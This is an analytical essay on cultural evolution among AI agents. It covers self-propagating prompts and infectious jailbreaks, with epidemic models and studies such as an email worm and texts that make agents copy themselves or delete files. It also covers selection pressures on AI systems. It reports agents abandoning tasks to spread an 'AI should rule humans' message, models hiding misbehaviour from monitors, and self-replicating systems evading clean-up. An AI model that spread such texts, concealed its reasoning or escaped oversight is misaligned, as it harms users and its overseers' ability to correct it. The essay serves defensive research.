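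Training can shape these attractors. When Perez and colleagues compared two base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, fine-tuning appeared to strengthen attraction towards low toxicity without clearly moving the attractor. It weakened attraction for difficulty and moved that attractor towards harder text. They suggest that fine-tuning strengthens attractors where people's preferences are strong and uniform. If so, widely shared values might have stronger attractors than disputed ones, but two pairs of models and four properties are weak evidence for that.

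Other results suggest similar attraction but don't isolate it. The student models that learned from teachers with favourite colours often came to favour a more common neighbouring colour, such as green instead of emerald, but they learned through training rather than by reading. In Chassang's beer economy, agents that rewrote their constitutions abandoned generosity, but selection was acting at the same time.

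### When every agent has the same weights

A chain of agents running on one model meets the theorem's assumption of a shared prior far better than a chain of people does. People differ in memory, interests and experience, so one person may restore what another left out. Agents running on one model are more like a single learner consulted repeatedly. Their answers still vary by chance, but any consistent bias acts in the same direction at every step.

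Small biases can have large effects. Suppose that each rewriting removes 3% of the remaining difference between a text and the model's preferred degree of caution. A single test would probably miss such a small change, but after 50 rewritings only 22% of the original difference would remain.

Shared weights also favour attraction over selection. Agents with the same weights tend to write similar texts, which gives content bias little variation to act on, but they can keep transforming texts even when all the texts are identical. Selection would matter more if the model had several attractors, as the Llama models seemed to have for positivity. For example, users who kept only the cheerful texts could then determine which cluster survived, even if they did not influence how agents rewrote each text.

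Mixing models changes where a chain settles but does not necessarily preserve the original message. In the earlier illustration, suppose that learners with a prior of 0.8 for A alternate with learners whose prior is 0.2. The chance that a learner holds A eventually alternates between 59% for those that lean towards A and 41% for those that lean towards B. The original message has no lasting influence in this chain either. When Perez and colleagues alternated Mistral and Llama agents, the attractor was often between those of the two models but sometimes outside that range, so a company can't assume that a second model will correct the first model's bias.

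Agreement between separate chains is weak evidence that a value has spread, because teams of agents running on the same model may each have reconstructed the same disposition independently, as the two AI chains did with the story of the lost daughter. An investigator could test for this by giving some teams a different model, or starting them with opposing principles, and checking whether they still agree.

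Why a value persists also determines how an operator could change it. If agents preserve the value by copying a file, editing the file should be enough. If they rebuild it from their weights, they may restore the old value as they repeatedly rewrite the text, and the operator would have to retrain the model or have software attach the new text unchanged at every step.

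## Self-propagating prompts and infectious jailbreaks

Agents preserve a text better by copying it than by rewriting it, and the text can contain an instruction to copy it. An agent that obeys the instruction passes the text to other agents, which may obey it too. Chain letters that promise luck to anyone who sends out ten copies spread among people in the same way. Texts that contain such instructions fit the idea of a meme better than most human culture does.

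### Memes and their critics

Dawkins introduced the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture that spreads by imitation, such as a tune or a catchphrase. He regarded memes as replicators, and thought that successful replicators last a long time, produce many copies and are copied accurately. For selection to act on replicators, they must also differ in ways that affect how many copies they leave, and the copies must inherit those differences.

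Critics of memetics, the study of culture as a population of memes, object that culture has no clear units, since a religion could be one meme or thousands. They also point out that people change much of what they repeat, so a successful variant may disappear before selection can make it common. Attraction theorists add that people may reconstruct similar ideas instead of copying them.

These objections mostly don't apply to a prompt that makes an agent reproduce it verbatim. Such a prompt has a clear beginning and end, so an observer can count its copies, and software can compare each copy with the original character by character. Reconstruction is also an unlikely explanation for a match, because two agents might come to value candour independently but would be unlikely to write the same 300 words about it. The critics' objections apply again once agents paraphrase the text instead of copying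 it exactly.

### The epidemic model

The formula for horizontal transmission assumed that nobody who adopts a trait ever gives it up. Epidemic models add recovery. Let c be the share of agents that carry a text, k the number of agents that each carrier contacts per round, and β the chance that one contact passes the text on. Let γ be the chance that a carrier loses the text in a given round, perhaps because an operator deletes it. Then the share of carriers in the next round is:

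c′ = c + kβ·c(1 − c) − γc

While carriers are rare, each one infects about kβ others per round and remains a carrier for an average of 1/γ rounds. The reproduction number is the average number of agents that one carrier infects in a population where nearly everyone is still susceptible:

R = kβ/γ

Suppose k is 4, β is 0.1 and γ is 0.2, so that R is 2. In a large population, 100 carriers become 120 after one round and about 620 after ten. Growth slows as more contacts reach agents that already have the text, and the share of carriers settles at 1 − 1/R, or 50%. If a filter reduces β to 0.04, R falls to 0.8. The 100 carriers then become 96 after one round, 66 after ten and 13 after fifty, because carriers recover faster than they infect other agents.

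The threshold of R = 1 describes averages, so chance can decide the outcome when there are few carriers. With R at 2 in this example, an outbreak that starts with one carrier still dies out about 43% of the time. Another assumption of the model is that any agent can meet any other. If agents can reach one another only through a coordinator, the outcome depends mostly on whether the coordinator becomes a carrier.

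### The experiments of 2024

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do something it was trained to refuse. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) tested whether a jailbreak could spread by itself. The experimenters simulated up to a million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, a small model that reads images as well as text. In each round, software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and stored the image in its own album. The experimenters had altered one image so that agents would tend to choose it and then write a particular harmful sentence.

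In groups of 256 agents, 90% had written the sentence within 15 to 17 rounds. In the simulation with a million agents, nearly all had done so within 27 to 31 rounds. According to the paper's opening figure, this second result began with a single infected agent, but according to its description of the experiment, the image started in 1,024 albums to save computing time. The larger number must be correct, because only the agent asking the question could infect its partner. The number of carriers could therefore grow by at most half per round on average, and one carrier would have led to well under half a million after 31 rounds.

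Because each agent asks a question in only half of the rounds, k is ½ and R is β/(2γ). The image therefore dies out if β is no greater than 2γ. Agents recovered because their albums had limited space and new images pushed out old ones. In one version of the attack, 78% of agents were writing the sentence in the sixteenth round when albums held ten images, and 54% when they held two. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that meets the recovery condition.

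The software copied the image between albums, so no agent had to be persuaded to pass it on. When the experimenters tried written instructions instead, they infected no agents.

In Morris II, a test by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi named after a 1988 internet worm, text spread between AI email assistants. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the updated version of the study. The assistants stored incoming messages and consulted them when writing new ones, so a poisoned message could copy itself into outgoing mail along with private details. The experiment used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, an assistant that sent 20 messages before anyone cleaned it would infect about four others. This was a controlled test, and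 nobody observed the worm in public email.

Lee and Tiwari (2024) found in *Prompt Infection* that malicious prompts could also replicate among cooperating agents, even when the agents did not share all their messages. Labelling messages from other agents considerably reduced the spread when combined with existing safeguards. All three studies tested much weaker models than those in use today, so their measurements of susceptibility are out of date.

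### Tests on newer agents

*AgentWorm* (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded on newer agents and entered the results into an epidemic model. Assuming five contacts per agent and a 5% chance of recovery in each cycle, it calculated reproduction numbers between 21 and 32, which would leave at least 95% of agents infected. These figures are therefore only partly based on measurements.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tracked actual transmission from agent to agent. They used four texts that they had optimised for spreading. Each contained an instruction to perform an action, ranging from creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. An agent carrying one of these texts met a fresh agent, and each had ten turns to work and exchange messages. The software then erased both agents' contexts but kept their files, and newly infected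 agents went on to meet other fresh agents.

Infection rates dropped slightly at the second meeting, then stayed roughly constant along the chain. In 88% of infections, the agent stored the text in a file that the software automatically added to the agent's instructions. These agents infected 55% of the agents they met next. Agents that stored the text elsewhere infected only 17%, mostly because they never tried to pass it on. At the 55% rate, R is above 1 if each carrier meets two susceptible agents before it recovers.

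Models differed in susceptibility in ways their general ability did not predict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the text and warned the other agent, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the text on, and those that believed they were on a social network were more suspicious of it.

The most effective defence was a short warning about self-spreading ideas, and it stopped all four texts completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tested more than 150 new texts designed to overcome the warning, and none got past the first agent. They ran this second test only on Haiku 4.5, so the warning might fail with a different model or against a more skilled attacker. Warned agents sometimes persuaded carriers to delete the text. In the epidemic model, the warning therefore lowers β and can raise γ.

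System-wide defences can have a similar effect. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four such defences cut the success rate of 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system from 31.2% to 4.2%. If β fell in the same proportion, any outbreak with an R below about 7.4 would drop below the threshold. This estimate is rough because not all of the attacks were self-propagating.

Self-propagating text spread much less easily through public posts than through conversation. In a local imitation of Moltbook, Papadopoulos and colleagues found no text that could infect a second agent through an infected agent's own post. They also searched about 700,000 posts from the real site, up to March 2026, and identified roughly 2,000 attempts by about 400 accounts to start something similar. In the most prominent campaign, seven accounts with closely synchronised activity wrote most of the posts. A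 few other agents joined in, but they stopped soon after those seven did. A text with an R below 1 can therefore look widespread for as long as someone keeps posting it. Crustafarianism, an invented religion, continued slightly longer than its main promoter did, though human interest may explain that.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) proposes an epidemic explanation for the attack on Hugging Face. It suggests that an agent seldom invents a prohibited strategy but readily continues one that another agent has started. In tests of 20 scenarios on four model configurations, agents caused harm in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks. When they received a record of harmful work in progress and an instruction to continue, the rate was 40% to 95%, and that was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone asked for the same harm directly.

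That result concerns only β, and probably overstates it for ordinary messages, because the agents received the record as work already under way. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the agents would pass the strategy on, and they acknowledge that the reports of the incident do not establish their explanation. METR found that most agents joined the attack to pursue a goal they already had, which also suggests that contagion was only part of the cause.

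Wu and colleagues also examined whether agents can communicate when operators believe they can't. With the default settings of one common testing tool, data passed between two environments that were supposed to be separate. An operator who assumes that k is zero may therefore be wrong. However, the researchers had supplied the address, so the test did not show that an agent would find this route on its own.

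### What spreads: a text, conduct or a value

A prompt can spread without producing the behavior the attacker intended. In some of Gu and colleagues' failed attacks, the image kept spreading from album to album, but the agents holding it stopped writing the harmful sentence. Someone who counted only copies of the image would have thought these attacks had succeeded.

In other experiments, the text did change agents' behavior while they had access to it. In a second set-up, Papadopoulos and colleagues had one agent send messages about an ideology to five others working on a shared software project. Haiku 4.5 agents that received messages about whale welfare began writing code to interpret whale calls. Some Gemini 3 Flash agents adopted the idea that AI should rule over humans, abandoned their tasks and wrote scripts to keep the message in place. More serious actions were rare. In one of 20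 trials, an agent sent a command to the cloud provider's internal server, without causing real harm. No GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5 agents adopted the idea that AI should rule over humans.

None of these studies shows that a value lasts after the text is removed. The chain experiments erased the agents' contexts, but the agents kept their files and could reread them before the experimenters assessed their views. The difference between 55% and 17% suggests that the effect depended on having the text in view.

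A more basic reason to doubt that such a value could last is that a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Removing the text and everything the agent wrote under its influence makes the agent identical to a copy that never received it. To last, the value must therefore survive in something the operator overlooked, such as a memory file, or enter the weights when a developer trains a model on the agents' output. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention training as a possible route but did not test it.

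### Whether self-propagating texts evolve

Even a text that infects a million agents evolves only if its variants spread at different rates and pass on their differences. Frequent losses in copying can cancel even a twofold advantage, as the Price equation example showed.

The ideological texts often lost their content when Papadopoulos and colleagues passed them along chains of agents. The agents paraphrased the messages and mixed them with their existing instructions. One message about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights and kept only the practice of recognising other minds. Another, about American dominance, turned into a reminder that the agents depended on the computers they ran on. The instruction to pass the message on survived even as the ideology faded, and the infection rate did not fall. Texts with instructions to copy them exactly preserved their ideology better.

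The four action texts provide the best evidence of evolution. Papadopoulos and colleagues passed them through 20 successive meetings, with 20 trials at each step, and deleted everything except the file that carried the text. Two texts remained mostly unchanged because altered versions soon died out. The other two accumulated changes, and in tests of 50 new meetings each, some of the versions that survived to the end infected more agents than the originals did. A few copies of one text had acquired a passage inviting later agents to alter it.

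This experiment had variation, inheritance and differences in spread, so it is evidence of selection on a small scale. But a variant can spread far by chance in a chain of this size, and testing several survivors makes it likely that at least one will look better than it is. Repeating the chains from the same starting texts would show whether the same kinds of change succeed each time. In ordinary use, agents also have other files and instructions and spend less time interacting with one another, any of which could disrupt inheritance.

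### Personas that spread through users

A self-propagating text can also pass through people. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes chatbot personas that claim to be sentient and lead their users to do things that promote the personas' apparent interests, including "awakening" more of them. Lopez calls them Spiral Personas because spirals are among their most common themes. Users post texts that Lopez calls seeds and spores online, and other people give these texts to their own chatbots. If a similar persona appears and its user posts more texts, the cycle repeats.

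The evidence comes from Lopez's reading of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and some other websites. It shows that many people posted strikingly similar material on behalf of chatbots, but not how common this is, because Lopez was looking for such accounts. It also includes no comparison with users who never saw a seed. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes the same investigation, so it adds no independent support.

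Similar personas could also arise separately. Papadopoulos and colleagues asked several models to write self-propagating texts and found that most of them returned to themes of consciousness, persistence and resonance, much like those in Lopez's cases. These themes were about as common in newly written texts as in those optimised for spreading, so the models' own tendencies explain most of the resemblance. Two users who talk at length about consciousness with the same model might therefore meet much the same persona even if no text passed between them.

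Calling the persona "parasitic" also implies that it benefits at its user's expense. Lopez considers most cases parasitic but also reports that many seem harmless and that psychosis is the exception. A reader commenting on the post suggests a simpler motive, that people who believe a chatbot is sentient may post its texts as a kind of humanitarian aid. This would explain the posting without any manipulation. It would not rule out a cycle, since texts can spread through kindness as well as deception, and the epidemic model requires only the rate at which people pass them on.

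Nobody has measured that rate. Researchers could start by giving the posted texts to some new chatbot sessions and unrelated texts of similar length and style to others, then counting how often the persona appears in each group. They would also need to know how many users who encounter the persona post texts of their own, and how many new users each post reaches. Without those numbers, the reports are compatible with an R above 1, an R below 1 with new conversations continually adding cases, or hardly any transmission. *Persona Parasitology* argues that the comparison with parasites should lead to predictions. One is that the personas would become rarer if people stopped sharing the texts, even if the chatbots stayed the same.

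## Selection on whole AI systems

A self-propagating prompt multiplies by causing agents to copy it. A whole AI system multiplies when a developer builds successors from it, when customers pay to run more copies of it, or when it gains resources that fund more copies. All its dispositions multiply with it, including any that contributed nothing to its success.

### Who selects

| Selector | Unit copied | Measure of success | Values it could favour |
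|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Weights, training data and methods carried into the next model | Test scores, safety checks, sales | Diligence and obedience, but also looking good in tests |
| Users and markets | Running copies of the chosen model, and variants that others fine-tune from it | Purchases and continued use | Helpfulness, but also flattery |
| Environments in which agents gain resources | Whole agents, with their instructions and memory | Money, computing power or access that pays for more copies | Growth, and keeping output instead of giving it away |

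Customers and developers can favor different traits, and they select at different speeds. Customers can switch models within days, while developers take months to train a new one. A flattering model could therefore come to run most of the agents in use before its developer can next select against flattery.

### The argument over domestication

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection and that competition would favour selfish ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense. One example is an AI system that reduces people's control by helping them build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. Competition would favour such a system if it were more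 useful to its buyers than a more transparent rival, even if it had no selfish motive.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) replied that meeting the minimal conditions for natural selection does not determine which traits will spread. They argue that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents, and they compare AI development to domestication. Developers can select for docility and obedience, so even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish systems. Boudry's essay for Human Progress, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, defines domestication as human control over reproduction. Domestication in this sense does not guarantee docility, since breeders have also produced dogs that attack other animals.

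In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in *PNAS*. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple digital organisms.

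*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, objects to the comparison with domestication mainly because breeders chose traits such as milk yield, which did not help animals escape control, whereas developers select for cognitive capacity, which might help AI systems do so. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that decades of selection for playing strength have not made chess computers harder to control. The example is weak because a chess program learns only to play chess. An agent that writes software and works on networks acquires the skills needed to evade control, although skill alone does not give it a reason to do so.

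Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing this. If copies of the model then perform ten million tasks a day, they misbehave about 1,000 times a day. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also selected on outward traits for millennia without understanding genetics. However, breeders never put millions of identical copies of one dog to work, as developers can with a model.

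The two sides also disagree about what counts as human control. Anyone can copy and modify a model with public weights, and Müller and colleagues argue that this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Even if a company selects for docility, platforms may later select for engagement, and attackers for offensive ability. Boudry replies that medieval crops also had thousands of independent breeders, and that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish in the same way. This is a good reply where preferences vary, but most buyers want cheap and fast systems. Boudry also blames human motives such as profit for the harm from engagement-seeking AI. That may be right, but selection still spreads the disposition to seek engagement.

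Deception is the hardest case for the domestication view. Boudry thinks most apparent deception by language models is a continuation of stories in their training data, and says that developers select against it by retraining models that show it. However, developers can select only against deception that they detect. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models that were strongly penalised for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

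Boudry condensed these arguments into a July 2026 commentary in *PNAS*. The commentary accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but maintains that AI systems are still domesticated. The longer essay makes the same point about the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents modify themselves. People chose the programming benchmarks that largely determine which agents leave descendants.

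### Systems that reproduce without supervision

Both sides accept that AI systems competing and reproducing without human supervision could evolve selfish traits, and both support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They also agree that such systems would be hard to eradicate, because any imperfect attempt selects for the systems that escape it. Suppose 1 copy in 10,000 can hide, and each clean-up removes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of the hiding ones. If the survivors multiply back to their former numbers each time, hiding copies make up 0.5% of the population after one clean-up, 20% after two and 93% after three.

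They disagree about how close this situation is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there, but acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. A system that can copy itself once is also far from a population whose variants compete over many generations.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to measure how evolvable an AI system is. They would check whether the system can create new instances and whether its prompts, memories or code persist in later ones. They would also check how those vary, what selects among them, and what the system can reach, such as cloud servers. Developers would have to record each variant's descent. These checks are more useful than arguing over whether a system is "domesticated",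 because a system can meet some of the conditions and not others.

There is even more disagreement about the consequences. Szathmáry has warned that evolvable AI could replace or dominate humans. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently and well-behaved AI systems help hunt down the others. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because most computer viruses change only when a person rewrites them or in ways a person programmed, whereas an AI agent could devise its own changes.

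Escaped systems might also keep some of the traits they were bred for. A reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs are still more likely to lick people than to bite them. The biological review *Getting Back to Nature* supports a mixed expectation, since domestication often leaves organisms less able to thrive in the wild, yet many have returned to it, sometimes to people's great frustration.

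### What a rewarding environment selects for

Brennan and colleagues model mathematically how selection by reward affects an agent's values. They consider a lineage, meaning all the copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy faces the same situation, such as an urgent request for a confidential document. Each copy either completes the task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. The environment then rewards one of these actions for the whole generation. Copies that took the rewarded action leave m successors each, and the rest leave none.

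Let p be the probability that the environment rewards the task, and f the share of copies that complete it. The lineage's long-run growth rate is:

log m + p·log f + (1 − p)·log(1 − f)

Its derivative, p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), is zero when f = p. If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time, the lineage grows fastest when 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule. A single copy that always completed the task would succeed 80% of the time instead of 68%, but if every copy did so, the lineage would die out the first time the environment rewarded following the rule. Even with f at 90%, a lineage would be only about 1% as large after 100 generations as one with f at 80%.

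This result depends on all copies sharing the same fate. If each copy faced its own independent judge, the best lineage would always complete the task. If fates were shared half the time, f would be 88%. The model therefore fits the case of a regulator who bans every copy of an AI system after one scandal better than that of thousands of customers who each judge their own agent.

Brennan and colleagues compare three ways of setting f. An agent that cares only about the task does best in a sandbox where an automated scorer checks nothing else, then dies out among people who sometimes reward good conduct. An agent that gives fixed weights to the task and the rule can be bought, because a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule even where people never reward breaking it. The third agent learns from experience:

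f = (α + k)/(α + β + n)

Here n is how often the lineage has met the situation, k is how often the environment rewarded the task in it, and α and β express the lineage's initial leaning. With enough experience, f approaches p in every situation. Brennan and colleagues call this socialisation when people supply the rewards. In their simulation of 144 situations, the learning agent outperformed the best fixed weights after about nine encounters with each situation.

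Selection can produce the same pattern without learning. If a population starts with many lineages, each with its own fixed f, those whose f best matches the environment grow fastest. With a suitable initial spread, the population's average f follows the learning formula exactly, so it is impossible to tell from the average alone whether learning or selection produced it.

A new environment can undo what an earlier one taught. For example, suppose α and β are 1 and a lineage has met a situation 100 times without the environment ever rewarding the task. It then breaks the rule about 1% of the time. Ten rounds in a sandbox that rewards only the task raise this to about 10%, and 100 rounds raise it to 50%. Longer socialisation therefore delays a full reversal, but violations become common much earlier. Agents that forget old experience are more vulnerable. A built-in prohibition would not erode,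 but experience could not correct it if it were mistaken.

A system can match its rewards without having good values. If people mistakenly reward rule-breaking 5% of the time, the fastest-growing lineage breaks the rule 5% of the time. Brennan and colleagues tested only small neural networks, so their experiments do not establish that deployed language models learn this way.

### The farming game

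In Chassang's beer economy, humans do no selecting. They write the first constitutions and then lose control. Each simulation has 100 farms, half growing hops and half barley, and lasts for 100 rounds. An agent reads its partner's constitution before deciding whether to trade, and neither gets any beer unless both agree. In each round, 40 farms die. The more beer an agent has kept for expansion, the more likely it is to win a replacement farm, which inherits that agent's constitution.

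Unconditional altruists lose because they have less to invest than selfish agents. A rule against trading with selfish agents removes their advantage, but the rule is unstable because nobody punishes agents that share but are willing to trade with selfish ones. Such agents can become common, and selfish agents can then exploit them. Chassang's strict enforcers prevent this by also refusing to trade with agents that lack the same trading rules.

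Suppose that a share u of the population is selfish, that the rest are strict enforcers, and that enforcers give humans a share s of their beer. Since each type trades only with its own kind, a selfish agent's expected investment is u, and an enforcer's is (1 − s)(1 − u). These are equal when:

u = (1 − s)/(2 − s)

If s is one half, the tipping point is a selfish share of one third. Enforcers drive out a selfish minority smaller than that, but a larger one takes over. Winning back a selfish population is harder, because enforcers must first exceed two thirds of it.

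Chassang shows that when agents change type rarely and at random, this asymmetry lets selfish agents dominate in the long run. The ratio of the time the population spends as all enforcers to the time it spends as all selfish agents approaches (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹, where N is the number of agents. Even with 10 agents and s at one half, enforcers prevail only about 0.2% of the time.

Pragmatic enforcers avoid the trap by acting on their principles only when there are many of them. In the mathematical model, they trade with anyone and keep all their beer while they are a minority, so they grow as fast as selfish agents. If they start sharing only above the two-thirds threshold, they prevail at least half of the time. In the simulation, agents could not see how many others shared their principles, so they relied on their partner's constitution and on the average share of beer that humans received in the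 previous round. They always gave humans some beer.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total given to humans | Total beer produced | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Rejects selfish partners | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Strict enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

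Strict enforcement preserved sharing longer than the simpler rule, but people received hardly any more beer because so many trades failed. Pragmatic enforcers gave people about a quarter more beer than agents under either of those rules, though the difference was only borderline significant with ten runs of each version. Sharing declined under all four constitutions. By the last 20 rounds, it had fallen to about 6% under the first three, although many constitutions still mentioned humans. Agents also kept rejecting trades after most of the sharing that enforcement was meant to protect had disappeared.

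Selection may explain less of this decline than the mathematical model implies. In each round, an agent had a 25% chance of having to rewrite one of its principles, of which it had up to ten, from scratch. With ten principles, each would face about a 2.5% risk per round, and only 8% of copies would survive 100 rounds even without selection. Chassang set the rates of death and rewriting high to limit computing costs, so the speed of the collapse is weak evidence about real systems. The enforcers' constitutions also mentioned sharing with humans in more than one principle, which may have helped that value survive random rewriting. Mentioning it in as many of the altruists' principles would test this.

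Two of the model's assumptions are especially demanding. The first is that agents can read one another's constitutions, whereas a real agent might display one text and follow another. Chassang suggests that agents could judge partners by their past choices instead. The second is that agents are copied whole, so a persuasive idea cannot spread between farms on its own, as ideas did in the attack on Hugging Face. Enforcement also requires agents to need one another to produce anything, so it would fail if one system could do everything itself.

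### Why cultural group selection gives less help

Human societies sustain many norms that disadvantage the individuals who follow them. One explanation is cultural group selection, in which groups with different norms compete, and those whose norms promote cooperation grow faster, win conflicts or attract imitators. Punishing cheats also disadvantages the punisher, but Robert Boyd and colleagues argued in 2003 that it can spread through group selection because it keeps a group cooperative.

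The Price equation can separate selection between groups from selection within them. For example, two groups of 100 agents each might contain 80 and 20 cooperators respectively. Each agent leaves one successor, plus a bonus equal to the share of cooperators in its group, minus 0.2 if it cooperates. The table compares this case with one in which humans receive the benefit of cooperation, so no agent gets the bonus.

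| | Group receives the benefit | Humans receive the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the more cooperative group afterwards | 164 | 84 |
| Size of the less cooperative group afterwards | 116 | 96 |
| Effect of selection between groups | +5.1 points | −2.0 points |
| Effect of selection within groups | −2.3 points | −3.6 points |
| Cooperators in the whole population | 50% → 52.9% | 50% → 44.4% |

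Cooperators become a smaller share of both groups whether the benefit of cooperation goes to the group or to humans. When the group receives the benefit, the more cooperative group grows enough to make up for this decline. When humans receive it, the more cooperative group shrinks, so selection between groups also works against cooperation. Chassang's agents are in the second situation, because the beer they send to humans does not expand their farms.

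People could change the outcome if they controlled something the agents needed, such as computing power. If they gave more of it to populations that served them well, generosity towards humans would help a population grow. People would then be acting as breeders again, and would have to judge the agents by their outward behaviour.

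## Directed design and the inheritance of acquired traits

A breeder can only choose among the animals that are born, but AI developers can also build a chosen trait into the next system and pass on to it whatever the last one learned. Critics of cultural evolution theory have long argued that people likewise design cultural traits and pass on what they learn, so a theory borrowed from Darwin cannot explain culture. If they are right, the theory should be even worse at explaining AI systems, some of which now rewrite their own code.

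### Two ideas that are easy to confuse

Lamarckian inheritance is the inheritance of traits that a parent acquired during its lifetime. Variation is directed when new variants arise because they serve a goal. Buskes (2013) treats the two as separate objections to a Darwinian account of culture and argues that neither refutes it.

Directed design and the inheritance of acquired traits can each occur without the other. A cook who spills chilli into a sauce, likes it and teaches the recipe to her daughter passes on an acquired trait that nobody planned. A scientist who edits a gene to protect wheat from a fungus directs variation, but the parent plant never acquired any resistance. The same combinations occur among AI systems, where agents can keep skill files (written instructions for a type of task).

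| Change | Passes on something acquired in use | Aims at a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Software alters a prompt at random | No | No |
| An agent saves a habit that it fell into by accident | Yes | No |
| A developer writes a new rule for the next model | No | Yes |
| An agent tests several repairs and saves the best in a skill file | Yes | Yes |

People teach others what they have learned, but whether this is Lamarckian depends on what plays the part of the genes. *Social Evolution is Lamarckian* points out that if passing on anything acquired counted as Lamarckian inheritance, then one animal giving another its fleas would count too. It cites the philosopher David Hull, who argued in 1982 that inheritance must be distinguished from infection. For an animal to inherit its parent's stronger muscles in Lamarck's sense, exercise would have to change the hereditary material that the parent passes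 on. The spread of an idea from one mind to another may be closer to infection than to inheritance.

The distinction between catching a trait and inheriting it is easier to draw for AI systems, because their weights are separate from their context. An agent that copies another agent's memory file catches a trait, but its weights stay the same. If agents instead work out how to handle a difficult kind of request, and a developer fine-tunes the next model on their transcripts, then what they acquired while running changes the weights that every copy of the new model shares. This is much closer to Lamarck's idea that offspring inherit acquired traits.

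Lamarck thought a species changed because its members changed in the same direction, whereas Darwin thought it changed because some members left more descendants than others. A population can inherit acquired traits and still change in Darwin's way, provided that its members differ and some leave more copies. Whether cultural evolution is called Lamarckian therefore matters less than the dispute over the label suggests.

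### Foresight and blind variation

Directed variation is the more serious objection. Mesoudi (2007), in *Foresight in cultural evolution*, quotes an anthropologist, a historian, a sociologist and a psychologist who all argue that culture does not evolve as species do, because evolution is blind and people plan ahead. "Blind" here means only that useful mutations are no more likely to occur when an organism needs them. In 1943, Luria and Delbrück tested this by exposing separate colonies of bacteria to a virus. If the virus had caused helpful mutations, the colonies should have become about equally resistant. Instead, resistance varied between colonies, as expected if the mutations had arisen by chance before exposure.

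Mesoudi replies that foresight is only prediction, which can be wrong. Some biological processes also favour useful results. Rats, for example, readily associate illness with a taste or smell but not with a sound, so what they learn about food is better than a random guess. Human foresight also has a poor record. Thomas Edison, for example, intended his 1877 phonograph mainly for office dictation and opposed its use for music. Mesoudi accepts that selection would have no role if foresight were perfect, because every innovation would already be the right one.

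Gabora (2011) draws the opposite conclusion. She argues that the creative processes that produce novelty matter more to culture than biased copying does, and that acquired change is so common that natural selection is the wrong framework. She adds that nobody has an objective way to measure cultural fitness. *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021) rejects both the claim that directed variation refutes the theory and the claim that cultural variation is blind. That seems right, because Darwin's argument, as Mesoudi summarises it, needs variation, competition and inheritance, but the variation need not be blind. *Guided variation*, a chapter on creativity, describes similar defences, which accept the critics' facts but deny that these facts destroy the analogy.

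### Guided variation: change without selection

Boyd and Richerson had already built directed change into their models in the 1980s, under the name guided variation. Each learner copies a person chosen at random, improves the trait through trial and error, and then serves as a source for others. Suppose that learning closes a fraction a of the gap between the copied value and the value H that trial and error favours. If X is the population's average, then in the next generation:

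X′ = X + a(H − X)

Suppose X starts at 10, H is 100 and a is 0.2. The average rises to 28 after one generation and to about 90 after ten. No teacher attracts more learners than any other, so selection contributes nothing to the rise.

Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, simulated selection and biased transformation in one population. With some probability, a learner copied the member with the highest trait value, and otherwise it copied a random member. It then changed the value by a random amount, which could be skewed upwards. Either the preference for the best member or the upward skew was enough to move the average from 10 to nearly the maximum of 100. Selection worked better in larger populations, where the best member tends to be further above average. An upward skew doesn't need a large population, because it applies to every learner. A company with four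 models can therefore gain little from selecting among them, but it can still improve all four by design.

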